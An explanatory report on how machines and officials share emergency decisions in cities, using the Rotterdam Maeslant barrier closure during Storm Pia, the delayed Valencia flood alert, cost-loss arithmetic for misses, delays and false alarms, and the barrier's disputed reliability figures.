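# Automated and human decisions in city emergencies: floods, grid failures and epidemics

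## What a city decides in an emergency, and what machines already decide

City emergency management is the work of noticing a danger, such as a flood, a power failure or an epidemic, and acting on it before it does most of its harm. Machines already take some of the decisions this involves, and officials take the rest. In December 2023 a computer closed the storm surge barrier that protects Rotterdam while its crew looked on. In October 2024 a flood alert to people in the Valencia region of eastern Spain waited for a regional minister's go-ahead, if the technician whose testimony appears in Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert* is right. (Ara is a Catalan newspaper, and DANA is the Spanish term for the type of storm that caused the flood.)

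In *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman write that a computer system "decides" whether the Rotterdam barrier closes, and they put the verb in quotation marks. Their caution is fair, since the computer only compares a forecast with a fixed number. But the doors then move without anyone's consent, which is what matters to the people living behind them. A system that decides and acts without a person approving each action is an autonomous system, however simple its rule is.

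### Four steps from measurement to action

In any emergency decision, people or machines measure the danger, predict how it will develop, decide what to do and act. The closure of the Rotterdam barrier during Storm Pia involved all four steps. *Stormvloedrapport SR101* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the storm hour by hour for Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch national water authority.

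Gauges along the coast and rivers routinely recorded water levels, and stations in the North Sea recorded wind and waves. Weather models used the state of the atmosphere to forecast the wind, and sea models used that forecast to predict water levels. More than a week ahead, forecasters could see a surge coming from 50 runs of one weather model, each with slightly different starting conditions. Together these runs are called an ensemble. The runs gave widely different heights for the surge. Finer models covered the last 48 hours. At 10:00 on 21 December, the forecasters predicted a peak of 3.10 metres above the Dutch reference level at Hoek van Holland, on the seaward side of the barrier. The sea reached 3.13 metres that night.

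The decision followed a rule that engineers had set long before, which was to close the barrier if the expected water level exceeded 3.00 metres at Rotterdam or 2.90 metres at Dordrecht, further inland. At about 01:00 on 21 December the barrier's computer paged the crew, with closure due at 20:10. Carrying out the decision took most of a day. The port received a first warning at 12:10 and a request to stop shipping at 16:30, and the signals for ships turned red at 18:30. The doors floated out on schedule at 20:10 and rested on the river bed by about 21:30.

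The machine probably got the answer right, but the margin was thin. The official forecast for Rotterdam with the barrier open was 3.00 metres, exactly the closing level, and elsewhere on the coast that night the forecasts ranged from 3 centimetres too low to 58 centimetres too high. A fixed rule acts on the forecast, including any error in it. The water level measured at Rotterdam cannot confirm the forecast, because it peaked at 2.44 metres with the barrier shut. The close match at Hoek van Holland is better evidence that the closure was sound.

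Each step can be automated without the others. During the same storm, a team of forecasters used much the same measurements and models to warn water boards, provinces and emergency services, but people still carried out the last two steps, choosing what level of warning to issue for each stretch of coast and when. Work was divided differently in Valencia, where a technician had the alert ready at 18:38 in the software that sends messages to mobile phones, according to testimony that Ara reported. Sending it therefore needed hardly any human work, but people still had to decide whether to do so.

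### Rules, models, controllers and agents

Much confusion about "AI in emergencies" comes from treating very different machines as one thing. The oldest kind is the automatic rule, a fixed instruction that a machine carries out when a measurement crosses a set value, with no learning involved. The Rotterdam barrier follows such a rule, though the number it tests is a forecast. Anyone can read the rule and object to it, so engineers and politicians can debate the 3.00-metre threshold in a quiet year rather than during a storm.

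A learned prediction model estimates what will happen from patterns in past data, while an older forecasting model uses equations that scientists wrote. Dublin City Council plans to pilot an AI early warning system for major floods, according to The Dublin Channel's *Dublin partners plan smarter alerts for severe flooding*, which relayed the council's notice in November 2026. A system like this predicts floods, but someone else still has to close the roads.

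A learned controller sets the pump, valve or switch itself, following a policy acquired from data or from trial and error in simulation. In cities, the natural use is drainage, where a controller can hold stormwater in one basin while another empties to keep sewers downstream from overflowing. Engineers have trained such controllers largely on simulated storms.

An AI agent uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to plan steps, use software tools and act on the results. The closest thing to one in a city's emergency service is probably an automated call-taker. In New Orleans, AI screens some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when no human call-taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). WHRO's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026) reported that an AI may answer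 the police non-emergency line in Norfolk, Virginia. Both jobs are modest, but the one in New Orleans carries some authority, because a caller who needs an ambulance may wait if the software mistakes a second crash for a repeat report of the first.

In these examples, the machines that can close a waterway or cut the power to a district mostly run on fixed rules, while most of the newer AI gives advice. The Fraunhofer institutes, a German applied research network, are developing a dashboard for local governments that combines data from many sources in a crisis. Fraunhofer's *An AI-Driven Platform to Better Protect the Public* (2026) presents it as help for decision-makers, who still make the decisions. Staff in emergency call centres seem to want the same arrangement. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on 740 emergency communications professionals, who said that AI should start with routine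 work such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency lines, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers. The survey's headline figure, that 42% of 911 centres are "using, piloting or evaluating" AI, is limited evidence of adoption because it combines centres that are only evaluating AI with those already using it.

Capability explains only part of this. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems cope with the kinds of variation present in their training data but become unpredictable when a crisis falls outside it. That is a reason not to give a learned system control, but fixed rules handle surprises no better. The advantage of a fixed rule is that its owner can work out beforehand what it will do in a surprise, including when it will do the wrong thing.

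### Levels of automation and forms of supervision

Engineers were classifying degrees of automation long before language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) defined ten levels. At the lowest, a person makes the decision alone. At the next levels, the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level five, it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level six, it announces its choice in time for the person to stop it. From level seven up, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, giving less information at each higher level.

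A single scale of automation doesn't suit most real systems, because they automate some functions more than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. These are the four steps under other names, and a designer can choose a level of automation for each. The Rotterdam barrier is highly automated in both deciding and acting. Valencia's alert was highly automated in acting but hardly at all in deciding, and a single number for the whole system would hide that important difference. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An operator who used to close the gate now has to watch a computer close it, which takes a different skill.

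The idea spread into official guidance. FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, includes a table of levels alongside more practical requirements, such as keeping users informed of a system's operating mode and any failure. Jamieson and Skraaning call the underlying model one of "questionable predictive value" and doubt that it helps anyone design or run a highly automated system. By their argument, knowing that a system is at level six does not tell a city how well its operators will perform in an emergency. The levels are still reasonably useful for describing who does what.

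The middle of the ladder, where a person supervises a machine that could act alone, matters most for a city. Supervision there takes three forms. Under approval, the machine acts only if the person consents. Under veto, it acts unless the person stops it. Under takeover, it runs the operation and the person steps in when it fails. A city that chooses one of these forms is also choosing what happens by default when the person is absent, asleep or unsure. Under approval, nothing happens; under veto, the action goes ahead; and under takeover, the machine continues what it was doing, right or wrong.

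The Rotterdam crew had two of these powers. Zijderveld and colleagues describe its task as watching the closure and intervening if the computer seemed about to make a wrong decision (a veto) or broke down (a takeover). The crew needed neither power, but it could have used the veto, because the full crew was on site by about 03:00, seventeen hours before the doors moved.

Sharma and Pursiainen divide these arrangements differently. They group veto and takeover together as "human-on-the-loop", call approval "human-in-the-loop", and regard the line between those two as the crucial one. They add "human-in-command", in which people set the goals, limits and thresholds and the machine works within them. They would keep approval for high-consequence steps, such as restoring service after a failure, and human command for crises, especially unexpected ones. But they concede that stress and overload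 impair human judgement in those conditions. Most people would also call a storm surge at Rotterdam a crisis, yet engineers foresaw it in detail. How well officials understood an event in advance seems a better guide to what a machine may do than how serious the event is.

### Who holds the authority

A water authority, grid operator, regional emergency centre or health department often decides for a city instead of its council, and in most emergencies several of these decide together. On the night of storm Pia, Rijkswaterstaat ran the barrier, the national weather institute provided the weather information and the port authority stopped the ships. More bodies were involved in Valencia. According to testimony reported by Ara, the head of the 112 emergency call centre discussed an alert with an official of the central government's delegation, while an analysis unit drafted the text and the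 regional minister's department handled the decision. A separate river basin authority was also involved.

There are decent reasons for splitting authority this way. A river crosses municipal boundaries, so an agency that monitors only one town's stretch will detect a flood late. Whoever owns the pumps or power lines usually knows best what they can withstand. And some measures, such as confining people to their homes, restrict basic rights, so the law reserves them for officials who answer for them publicly. An order to stay indoors can't be issued automatically when a gauge passes a threshold, because it disrupts everyone's life, whereas closing a flood barrier for a night delays ships by some hours.

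Every handover takes time. The Dutch had settled how much beforehand, so the port knew it would get two hours to clear the waterway, and it did. In Valencia, according to an account reported by Ara, officials held back a finished message partly because they thought the mayors should hear first and partly because the minister doubted having the legal power to order people to stay inside. These were legitimate questions, but officials should have settled them months earlier, when they could have turned the answer into a pre-authorised action, one they agree to in advance and carry out when stated conditions are met.

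### How long there is to decide

The importance of these handovers depends on the decision window, the time between the first usable sign of danger and the point when acting can no longer prevent most of the harm. The length of this window differs enormously between floods, grid failures and epidemics.

On a power grid, the time available to respond is seconds or less. Supply and demand have to match continuously, and when a large power station drops out, the remaining generators slow down at once. If they slow too far, protective equipment disconnects them as well and the failure spreads. Sharma and Pursiainen list millisecond balancing and the prevention of cascading failures among the tasks that people are physically too slow to do. Officials can't approve or veto these actions as they happen, but they can make some choices beforehand, such as which districts lose power first.

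Floods leave a city minutes to hours to decide. A storm crossing the North Sea gives days of rough notice, and Dutch forecasters aim to issue firm warnings at least 12 hours before high water. Heavy rain on steep ground gives far less. Most of Valencia's victims disappeared between 19:00 and 20:00, according to the investigating judge's first report, as relayed by Safe Communities Portugal's *Spain/Floods*. The message was ready at 18:38, 22 minutes before that hour began. A person can approve a message in that time if they are at hand and already know what the law allows.

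An epidemic gives a city days, sometimes weeks, to decide, but waiting is still risky. Infected people take days to fall ill and longer to show up in hospital figures, so the first usable sign is already old when it arrives. Cases in an uncontrolled outbreak also keep multiplying. If they double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by 2^(d/T), so with a doubling time of three days, waiting one week means about five times as many infections. A week is still long enough for a health department to meet, take advice and explain its decision, so a machine doesn't need to act for it on grounds of speed. An automatic trigger for closing schools needs some other justification, such as a suspicion that officials with a week to decide will take the whole week.

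## How delay, misses and false alarms are weighed against each other

A quick decision leaves more time to prevent harm, but it is often less accurate than one a person has thought over. To compare the two, a city needs a common measure for delays, misses (failing to act when the danger is real) and false alarms (acting when it is not). Weather forecasters have long used the cost-loss model to weigh misses against false alarms, and adding one term extends it to delay.

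### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protective action costs C, that an unprotected city loses L if the danger arrives, and that it arrives with probability p. Acting costs C whatever happens, while doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when p exceeds C/L, which is called the cost-loss ratio. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, an article from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking whenever the forecast probability is above 0.1.

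A high share of false alarms doesn't prove that officials judged badly. If a town closes a riverside road every time the chance of flooding reaches 10%, up to nine in ten closures will prove unnecessary, even though each was the right decision. The false alarms may only mean that the precaution does little harm compared with the disaster.

The simple rule assumes that action prevents the whole loss, which late action can't do. Let a be the share of the loss that is still avoidable when action starts. This share falls towards zero as the decision window closes, so an official who waits to be sure may be able to prevent little of the loss. Acting now costs C + p(1−a)L on average, because part of the damage happens anyway, and doing nothing costs pL. Acting therefore has the lower average cost when p exceeds C/(aL). With C = 2 and L = 100, the threshold is about 2.2% if a is 0.9, 3.3% if a is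 0.6 and 20% if a is 0.1. Once a falls below C/L, acting costs more than doing nothing even if the danger is certain.

### A fast machine against a more accurate official

Real decision-makers also make mistakes. Let m be the miss rate, the share of real dangers in which they fail to act, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of safe occasions on which they act anyway. A miss costs L. A correct action costs C plus the damage it came too late to prevent, (1−a)L. A false alarm costs C, and correctly doing nothing costs nothing. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives:

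Expected loss = p[mL + (1−m)(1−a)L + (1−m)C] + (1−p)fC

If a = 1, this is the single-occasion formula that *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) derives for weather warnings.

In an invented city, L = 100, C = 2 and p = 0.1. A machine acts at once, so a = 0.9, but it misses 10% of real dangers and acts on 10% of safe occasions. When the danger is real, misses add 10 to the average loss, damage that happens despite prompt action adds 9, and the action itself adds 1.8. The sum is 20.8, which comes to 2.08 when multiplied by p. False alarms add 0.18, for a total of 2.26.

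An official in the same city takes longer but judges more accurately, with m = 0.05 and f = 0.03. By the time the official acts, a has fallen to 0.6. The official has half the machine's miss rate and less than a third of its false alarm rate, but the loss is 4.54, twice the machine's. Most of that loss is damage done while the official was deciding. A city that always acted at once, without looking at a forecast, would lose only 3.00.

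In a slower crisis, where the official also starts with a = 0.9, the official's loss is 1.69, which is lower than the machine's. The two break even when the official's a is about 0.84, so the official can take longer and still do better than the machine if the delay gives up less than about six percentage points of the avoidable loss. The choice between them depends on how much harm occurs during the extra time that accuracy takes.

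The cost of acting and the probability of danger also matter. In the table, the machine's and the official's error rates are unchanged, L is still 100, and the official's a is 0.6 except in the slow crisis.

| Situation | Machine's loss | Official's loss | Loss if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast crisis (C = 2, p = 0.1) | 2.26 | 4.54 | 10.00 |
| Slow crisis (C = 2, p = 0.1) | 2.26 | 1.69 | 10.00 |
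| Fast crisis, very costly action (C = 44, p = 0.1) | 9.82 | 9.67 | 10.00 |
| Fast crisis, rare danger (C = 2, p = 0.002) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Fast crisis, dearer action and rarer danger (C = 10, p = 0.01) | 1.27 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Raising the cost C alone does little to help the late official. With p at 0.1, C has to reach about 41 before the official does better than the machine, and above about 47 the city does better to use neither. The result is much more sensitive to how rare the event is. Once p drops below about 0.006, the official does better even at a cost of 2, because nearly every occasion is safe and the machine's false alarms add up. At p = 0.002 the machine does more harm than good. Stephenson proves more generally that as an event becomes vanishingly rare, a warning system is better than doing nothing only if it warns much less often than the event occurs.

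These rates also depend on what counts as one decision. An automated controller that checks a river gauge every hour makes 8,760 decisions a year. If 0.1% of them are needless closures, the city gets about nine a year. A false-alarm rate that looks tiny per decision may therefore be intolerable in a system that decides this often.

Some emergency managers accept a similar trade. Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* describes exercises that Thomas Manzini, a researcher at Texas A&M University, ran with practitioners in Florida. The practitioners were open to using damage information that was only 50% accurate if they had it within a day. But a wrong entry on a damage map may lead to little more than a wasted trip, and they would probably want more accuracy from software that ordered evacuations.

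### What the formula leaves out

The calculation needs C and L in the same unit, but many of the losses, such as a death or a month of confinement at home, have no agreed price. Any threshold for acting still implies one. An authority that orders a 5 million euro evacuation only if the chance of flooding is at least 2% behaves as if the flood would cost it 250 million euros. A council can use this arithmetic to check whether it values lives consistently across emergencies such as floods and heatwaves, even if it never agrees on what a life is worth.

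A city may also do better to limit its losses in the worst months than to minimize its average loss. Stephenson works through a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that occurs on one day in thirty, with protection costing a tenth of the loss. The average loss is lowest when the forecaster raises a false alarm on 8% of safe days, but the loss in unusually bad months is lowest at a rate of 23%. A city that could absorb many small expenses but not one ruinous month should therefore accept almost three times as many false alarms.

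The formula also assumes that the people who bear the burden of a precaution are the ones it protects. In practice, when an authority closes a riverside market, the stallholders lose income and the people who would have been caught there benefit. The avoidable share a also differs between people. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck southern Georgia in the United States on the same day in 2017. Of the 16 people killed, 11 were in two manufactured-home parks without storm shelters. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had no safe place to go. One of the towns had 19 minutes' official warning, which is much more useful to somebody with a basement than to somebody in a manufactured home. An average value of a would be wrong for both,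 and a city that relies on it may buy faster warnings when it needs shelters.

This weighing also depends on whether p is right. A forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated if events given a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time. Errors do the most damage near the threshold. In the invented city, a model that gives a 60% chance when it should give 40% does no harm, since the city acts either way. A model that gives 1% when the true figure is 5% leads the city to do nothing and lose 5 on average, when prompt action would have held the loss to 2.5. Such low probabilities are also the hardest to check, because a city may see only one or two of these disasters in a generation. A model with a good record can still go wrong through distribution shift, when the conditions it faces differ from those it was built on.

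Error rates are also estimates, and they can be badly wrong. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) compared language models' answers with real alerts from the US National Weather Service. In one condition, a model had no access to the alerts and was told to say so. Among cases in which an alert was in force, an automatic text search found false reassurance in 5.8%, while people labelling the answers by hand found it in 44.9% (31 of 69). None of the answers denied outright that an alert existed, which may be why a search for telltale phrases missed so many. A city that put the lower figure into the formula would judge the model to be much safer than it is.

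Average loss can be the same whether errors are scattered or one error is repeated everywhere. If each of a city's fifty districts has its own duty officer, who misses 10% of real dangers independently of the others, a citywide flood will leave about five districts unprotected, and rarely more than ten. If all fifty instead use the same program with the same miss rate, it will miss about one citywide flood in ten, leaving every district unprotected. The average is still five districts per flood, but when all fifty flood together, the loss in each is probably greater because none has crews or pumps to lend to the others. Stephenson notes that total losses also generally vary more when hazardous days come in runs, and that extreme losses depend heavily on this variation.

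Human decisions can also have this weakness, as when the alert for the whole Valencia region reportedly waited for one minister. But software can spread the same fault further, because many cities may use one supplier's product.

### Whether false alarms weaken later responses

The analysis so far has treated C as the only cost of a false alarm, but a false alarm may also make people ignore the next warning. Roulston and Smith (2004) added this effect to the cost-loss model and found that, with this effect included, a warning service can do better with a threshold above C/L. The evidence on whether people respond this way is mixed.

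Most of this research uses the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by an event, which can be much higher than the false-alarm rate f. The machine in the worked example acts on 10% of safe occasions, but half its alarms are false because safe occasions outnumber dangerous ones by nine to one. For tornado warnings in the United States, the false-alarm ratio is about 75%.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, holding other factors constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. False alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size. The paper concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties by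 accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms. This is serious evidence because it counts deaths rather than people's stated intentions. But the study didn't observe anyone ignoring a warning, so it is still an inference that false alarms raise casualties by making people ignore later warnings.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 severe weather events to see whether false alarms affected what people did. They estimated that the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower where a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher. Yet most people seemed unaware of how common false alarms were. About 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, though the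 true ratio in most areas was over 50%. Perhaps people learn from experience without being able to report what they have learned, or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some way that the analysis missed. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It combined four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States with county warning records. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. Those who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, possibly because people who pay attention to warnings also notice more false alarms. After a false alarm, respondents mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning itself.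 Lim and colleagues conclude that fears of a complacent public may be exaggerated. But their data could easily have missed a modest effect, because few respondents lived where warnings were reliable. The average county false-alarm ratio was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived where every recent tornado warning had been false.

Experiments avoid comparing unlike places but are less realistic. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of a series of winter nights. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details. Salting cost 1,000 imaginary dollars and an untreated freeze cost 5,000, so the cost-loss rule called for salting once the chance of freezing reached 20%. A computer aid advised salting at a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%,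 depending on the group, and from 68% to 53% of its recommendations were false alarms. The analysis covered 354 students.

Trust rose from 2.33 to 2.76 on a six-point scale as false alarms fell, but compliance was highest in the two middle groups and dropped at the 40% threshold, where the aid missed more freezes. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Showing people the probability of freezing alongside the advice worked better. Among those with the 20% threshold, it cut the average expected cost of a decision from about 1,050 dollars to 991. Obeying the aid would have cost 920, so even the students who saw the probability went against some good advice. The experiment shows that a warning service has better options than withholding warnings, although students deciding whether to salt pretend roads face a very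 different choice from a family deciding whether to leave home.

Newer work on floods suggests that false alarms and missed events do have some effect. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the performance of a flood early warning system affect casualties*, asked whether a municipality's record of false alarms and missed events affected its losses in Japan's 2018 floods, and answered "likely Yes". Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 residents of the Kyushu region. As in the American surveys, perceived false-alarm ratios were not significantly related to actual ones. But people who thought warnings were often false were less likely to evacuate, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues found. This tendency was weaker among people who felt positive about false alarms, for instance because they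 were pleased nothing had happened.

Phone data from the war in Ukraine directly shows how people responded to alerts. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. Another version of their paper, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, puts the sample at 17 million mobile devices. People moved quickly to shelter, but the response weakened over time. According to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023), public responsiveness and the government's communications prevented as many as 45% of casualties in the first few months. The later decline is probably weak evidence about the effect of false alarms in particular, since people under months of bombardment may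 stop sheltering because they are exhausted or have to work.

These studies suggest that false alarms do some harm to later responses, but less consistently than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. People's beliefs about warnings seem only loosely related to how accurate the warnings are, so explaining warnings could do much to shape those beliefs. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) similarly concludes that people generally keep responding if they understand the basis for a warning. Earlier tornado research reviewed by Lim and colleagues found that misses damage trust too. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2025) accordingly says officials may need to weigh warning fatigue against the consequences of people feeling they should have been warned.

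Even a moderate loss of compliance can reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose the machine issues warnings instead of moving a gate, and its false alarms have led some residents to ignore it. If only 70% of the city responds, so that both the cost and the benefit of responding fall to 70%, the machine's expected loss rises from 2.26 to 4.58. This is slightly worse than the late official's expected loss, provided that everyone still obeys the official. A flood gate closes whether or not the public trusts it, and a needless closure stops shipping for a night but doesn't make the gate less effective next time. A city can therefore tolerate more false alarms from a machine that acts on water or electricity than from one that has to persuade people to leave their homes.

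## Flood barriers, reservoirs and sewers that operate themselves

A flood gate depends on working software, pumps and motors, and on someone to monitor the water behind it, but not on the public's trust. Rotterdam's Maeslant barrier is a good test of automation because engineers have disputed its reliability almost since it opened in 1997. It stands in the New Waterway, the shipping channel between the port and the North Sea, and about two million people live behind it.

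### How the Maeslant barrier closes and reopens

The barrier has two hollow gates, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high, which rest in docks on opposite banks. A computer system called BOS controls when they close, according to *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact* (Waasdorp, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. BOS takes in weather forecasts, water levels and the condition of the barrier's equipment, and starts a closure when the forecast water level exceeds the closing level for Rotterdam or Dordrecht.

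These thresholds are lower than the level at which the dikes further inland would fail. Mooyaart's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (2025), explains that the margin allows for forecast errors, river water that collects behind the closed gates, and wind that piles the inland water up against one shore. Lower thresholds cause some unnecessary closures, but under the cost-loss rule these are worth accepting when a failure to close could cause very large losses.

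BOS also sets the closing time according to the flow of the Rhine. If the flow is below 6,000 cubic metres per second, the barrier can close once the sea passes 2.00 metres. If the flow is higher, the barrier closes at slack water, the short pause before the tidal current turns, to leave a basin inland for the river to fill.

A second control system then moves the gates. Water fills the docks until the gates float, and a motor unit on top of each gate drives it into the channel. The unit's weight tilts the gate slightly, so pumps keep adjusting the water inside the gate to hold it steady. According to Bakker and colleagues, each gate has thirteen compartments and about 35 pumps. Once in position, the gates take in water and sink onto a sill on the river bed. They stay almost weightless there, so they can rise quickly if something unexpected happens. To reopen the channel, the pumps empty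 the compartments, and the gates float up and return to their docks.

Zijderveld and colleagues report that by about 02:00 on the night of Storm Pia, the water was higher on the river side than on the sea side. The gates were fully afloat by about 04:00 and back in dock half an hour later, and ships were moving again before 05:00.

### Why a needless closure is dangerous

The Rhine keeps flowing while the gates are closed, so water builds up behind them. During Storm Pia the rivers were high but not extreme, yet the water inside rose above the falling sea in only about four and a half hours. With a fuller river or a longer storm, the barrier itself could cause a flood. In some storms, Mooyaart notes, the gates have to float up to release river water and then close again, which adds another point at which the equipment could fail.

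*Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999) describes the development of BOS, the barrier's control software, by the Dutch company CMG. The requirements allowed less than one failure to close the barrier in 10,000 attempts and less than one failure to open it in 100,000. The limit for opening was stricter because water pressing from the river side could destroy the barrier. An unnecessary closure would cost millions of guilders in delayed shipping.

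Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026), a review of the standards for barriers of this kind, found that Dutch law limits failures to close but not failures to open. When engineers model water levels behind the barriers, they assume that the barriers will open. The barriers' managers do track the risk of failure to open, and the review recommends studying it further and setting a requirement if it proves important. That seems overdue for the Maeslant barrier, since its designers considered failure to open more critical than failure to close.

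During Storm Pia, reopening was also a worry at the Eastern Scheldt barrier, further south, which can open only when the sea is lower than the water inside. The storm kept the following low tide so high that for a long time the crew didn't know whether they could open the barrier or would have to keep it shut through a second high water. In the end the sea dropped just far enough for it to open. An official who orders a closure may therefore be committing a region to a much longer one than planned.

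### The designers' case against human control

Chaudron and colleagues give human error as a reason for automating the barrier. They assumed that people fail about once in 1,000 attempts at complex tasks such as deciding when to close a barrier and then closing it. According to Mooyaart, the design limit for the whole barrier was also one failed closure in 1,000. A human operator's errors alone would have used up that limit, leaving no allowance for pump or motor failures, while software that met its target would use only a tenth of it.

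The argument is sound if both numbers are right, but neither came from experience with the barrier. The human figure was for complex tasks in general, and Chaudron and colleagues cite no measurements of barrier crews. The software figure was a requirement, and the developers used formal methods to meet it. These methods describe a program in mathematical notation precise enough to expose gaps and contradictions. The developers wrote 20,000 lines of formal specification and 450,000 lines of code.

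This work found significant errors in early designs. But the developers applied the most rigorous methods only to small parts of the design, and they did not fully prove any line of the code correct. Chaudron and colleagues say that none of the techniques recommended for such systems can fully assure reliability. The developers improved the software through careful engineering, but they could not show that way that it would fail less than once in 10,000 times.

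### How the reliability figures changed

Experts at Rijkswaterstaat began to doubt the figures soon after the barrier was delivered. The estimates and requirements since then have differed enormously.

| Stage | Chance of failing to close, per closure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Original design limit, whole barrier | 1 in 1,000 | Mooyaart |
| Original requirement, software only | Below 1 in 10,000 | Chaudron and colleagues |
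| Reassessment in 2003, whole barrier | About 1 in 10 | Mooyaart |
| Current legal limit, whole barrier | 1 in 100 | Rijkswaterstaat |

In its 2003 reassessment, the consultancy NRG estimated the risk at a hundred times the design limit. Mooyaart gives two main reasons. The designers had estimated one failure probability for all the software, while NRG estimated one for each task, and even NRG's lowest figure for a single task was higher than the designers' figure for all of them. The designers had also assumed that a first-rate safety organisation would run the automated barrier, but Rijkswaterstaat had not set one up.

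Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could not meet the original limit. A 2006 study found that relaxing it to 1 in 100 would mean raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes, so the authority adopted the looser limit. This was reasonable because higher dikes can make up for a less reliable gate, but it may not remain so. Mooyaart calculates that failure to close already accounts for more than 70% of Rotterdam's flood frequency, and that about 25 centimetres of sea-level rise could make the economically best limit ten times stricter. On the nearby Hollandsche IJssel, the authorities are already tightening a barrier's limit from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,500.

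To meet the 1 in 100 limit, Rijkswaterstaat gave people a role in operating the barrier again. It drew up formal procedures for repairing faults during a closure and began to plan maintenance according to risk. If the automatic system fails in 1 of every 10 closures and the crew fails to repair the fault in time in 1 of every 10 of those cases, the barrier fails in 1 of every 100 closures. Such a crew would be far less reliable than the designers assumed people to be, but it would still cut the barrier's failure rate to a tenth.

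That calculation works only if the two kinds of failure are independent. A power cut in a storm could both stop the pumps and make them harder for the crew to repair. Identical parts can also fail together for the same reason, so Mooyaart recommends a closer look at the many matching components in the system that fills and empties the gates.

Waasdorp's thesis suggests that much may depend on these repairs. Engineers estimate the barrier's reliability with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failed closure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and then add human repairs in a separate model. Without the repairs, the fault tree gave a 70% chance of failure. Moving the software for the dock doors up one reliability class cut this to 56%.

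The 70% figure is probably much too high. The tree uses an outdated method for estimating software failures, and it gives some parts a failure probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1. If the figure were correct, crews would have had to fix about 69 of every 70 failed closures to meet the legal limit. Waasdorp found that nobody had properly verified how reliable those human repairs were.

Waasdorp then looked for causes of failure missing from the official analysis and examined three in detail: ageing parts, the unverified human repairs and events whose probability is very uncertain. Including them could raise the estimated chance of failure tenfold or cut it by up to half. For a barrier that exactly meets the legal limit, the estimate would then be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 200. Much of this rests on expert judgement, so it is better evidence of how uncertain the official figure is than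 of the true figure.

The barrier's record of closures won't soon show how reliable it is. Storm Pia caused its first closure at the normal threshold. A barrier that fails one time in 10 would still have a 90% chance of passing that test. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, engineers would need about 300 consecutive closures without a failure. Test closures help, but they rarely take place in full storm conditions.

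Mooyaart also describes the official model, which contains more than 1,200 pages of fault trees, as difficult, perhaps impossible, to adapt. A reliability figure that outsiders can't check is a weak basis for deciding how much human backup a city needs.

An expert told Waasdorp that the computer is less likely to make a wrong decision as a storm gets worse, presumably because the forecast is then far above the threshold. It is most likely to choose wrongly in a borderline storm like Pia, when a mistake would usually do the least harm. A broken pump, however, is just as serious in the worst storm.

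Keeping a capable crew is difficult when the barrier closes so rarely. Bakker and colleagues say that Rijkswaterstaat struggles to attract young technical staff and keep them long enough to pass on what they know. Crew members who have hardly ever seen a real closure also need some way to practise. Rijkswaterstaat and its partners have built a prototype digital twin, a computer model of the barrier that can replay past closures from recorded data and simulate new ones. Most of the staff who tested it were positive, though the hands-on technicians were more reserved.

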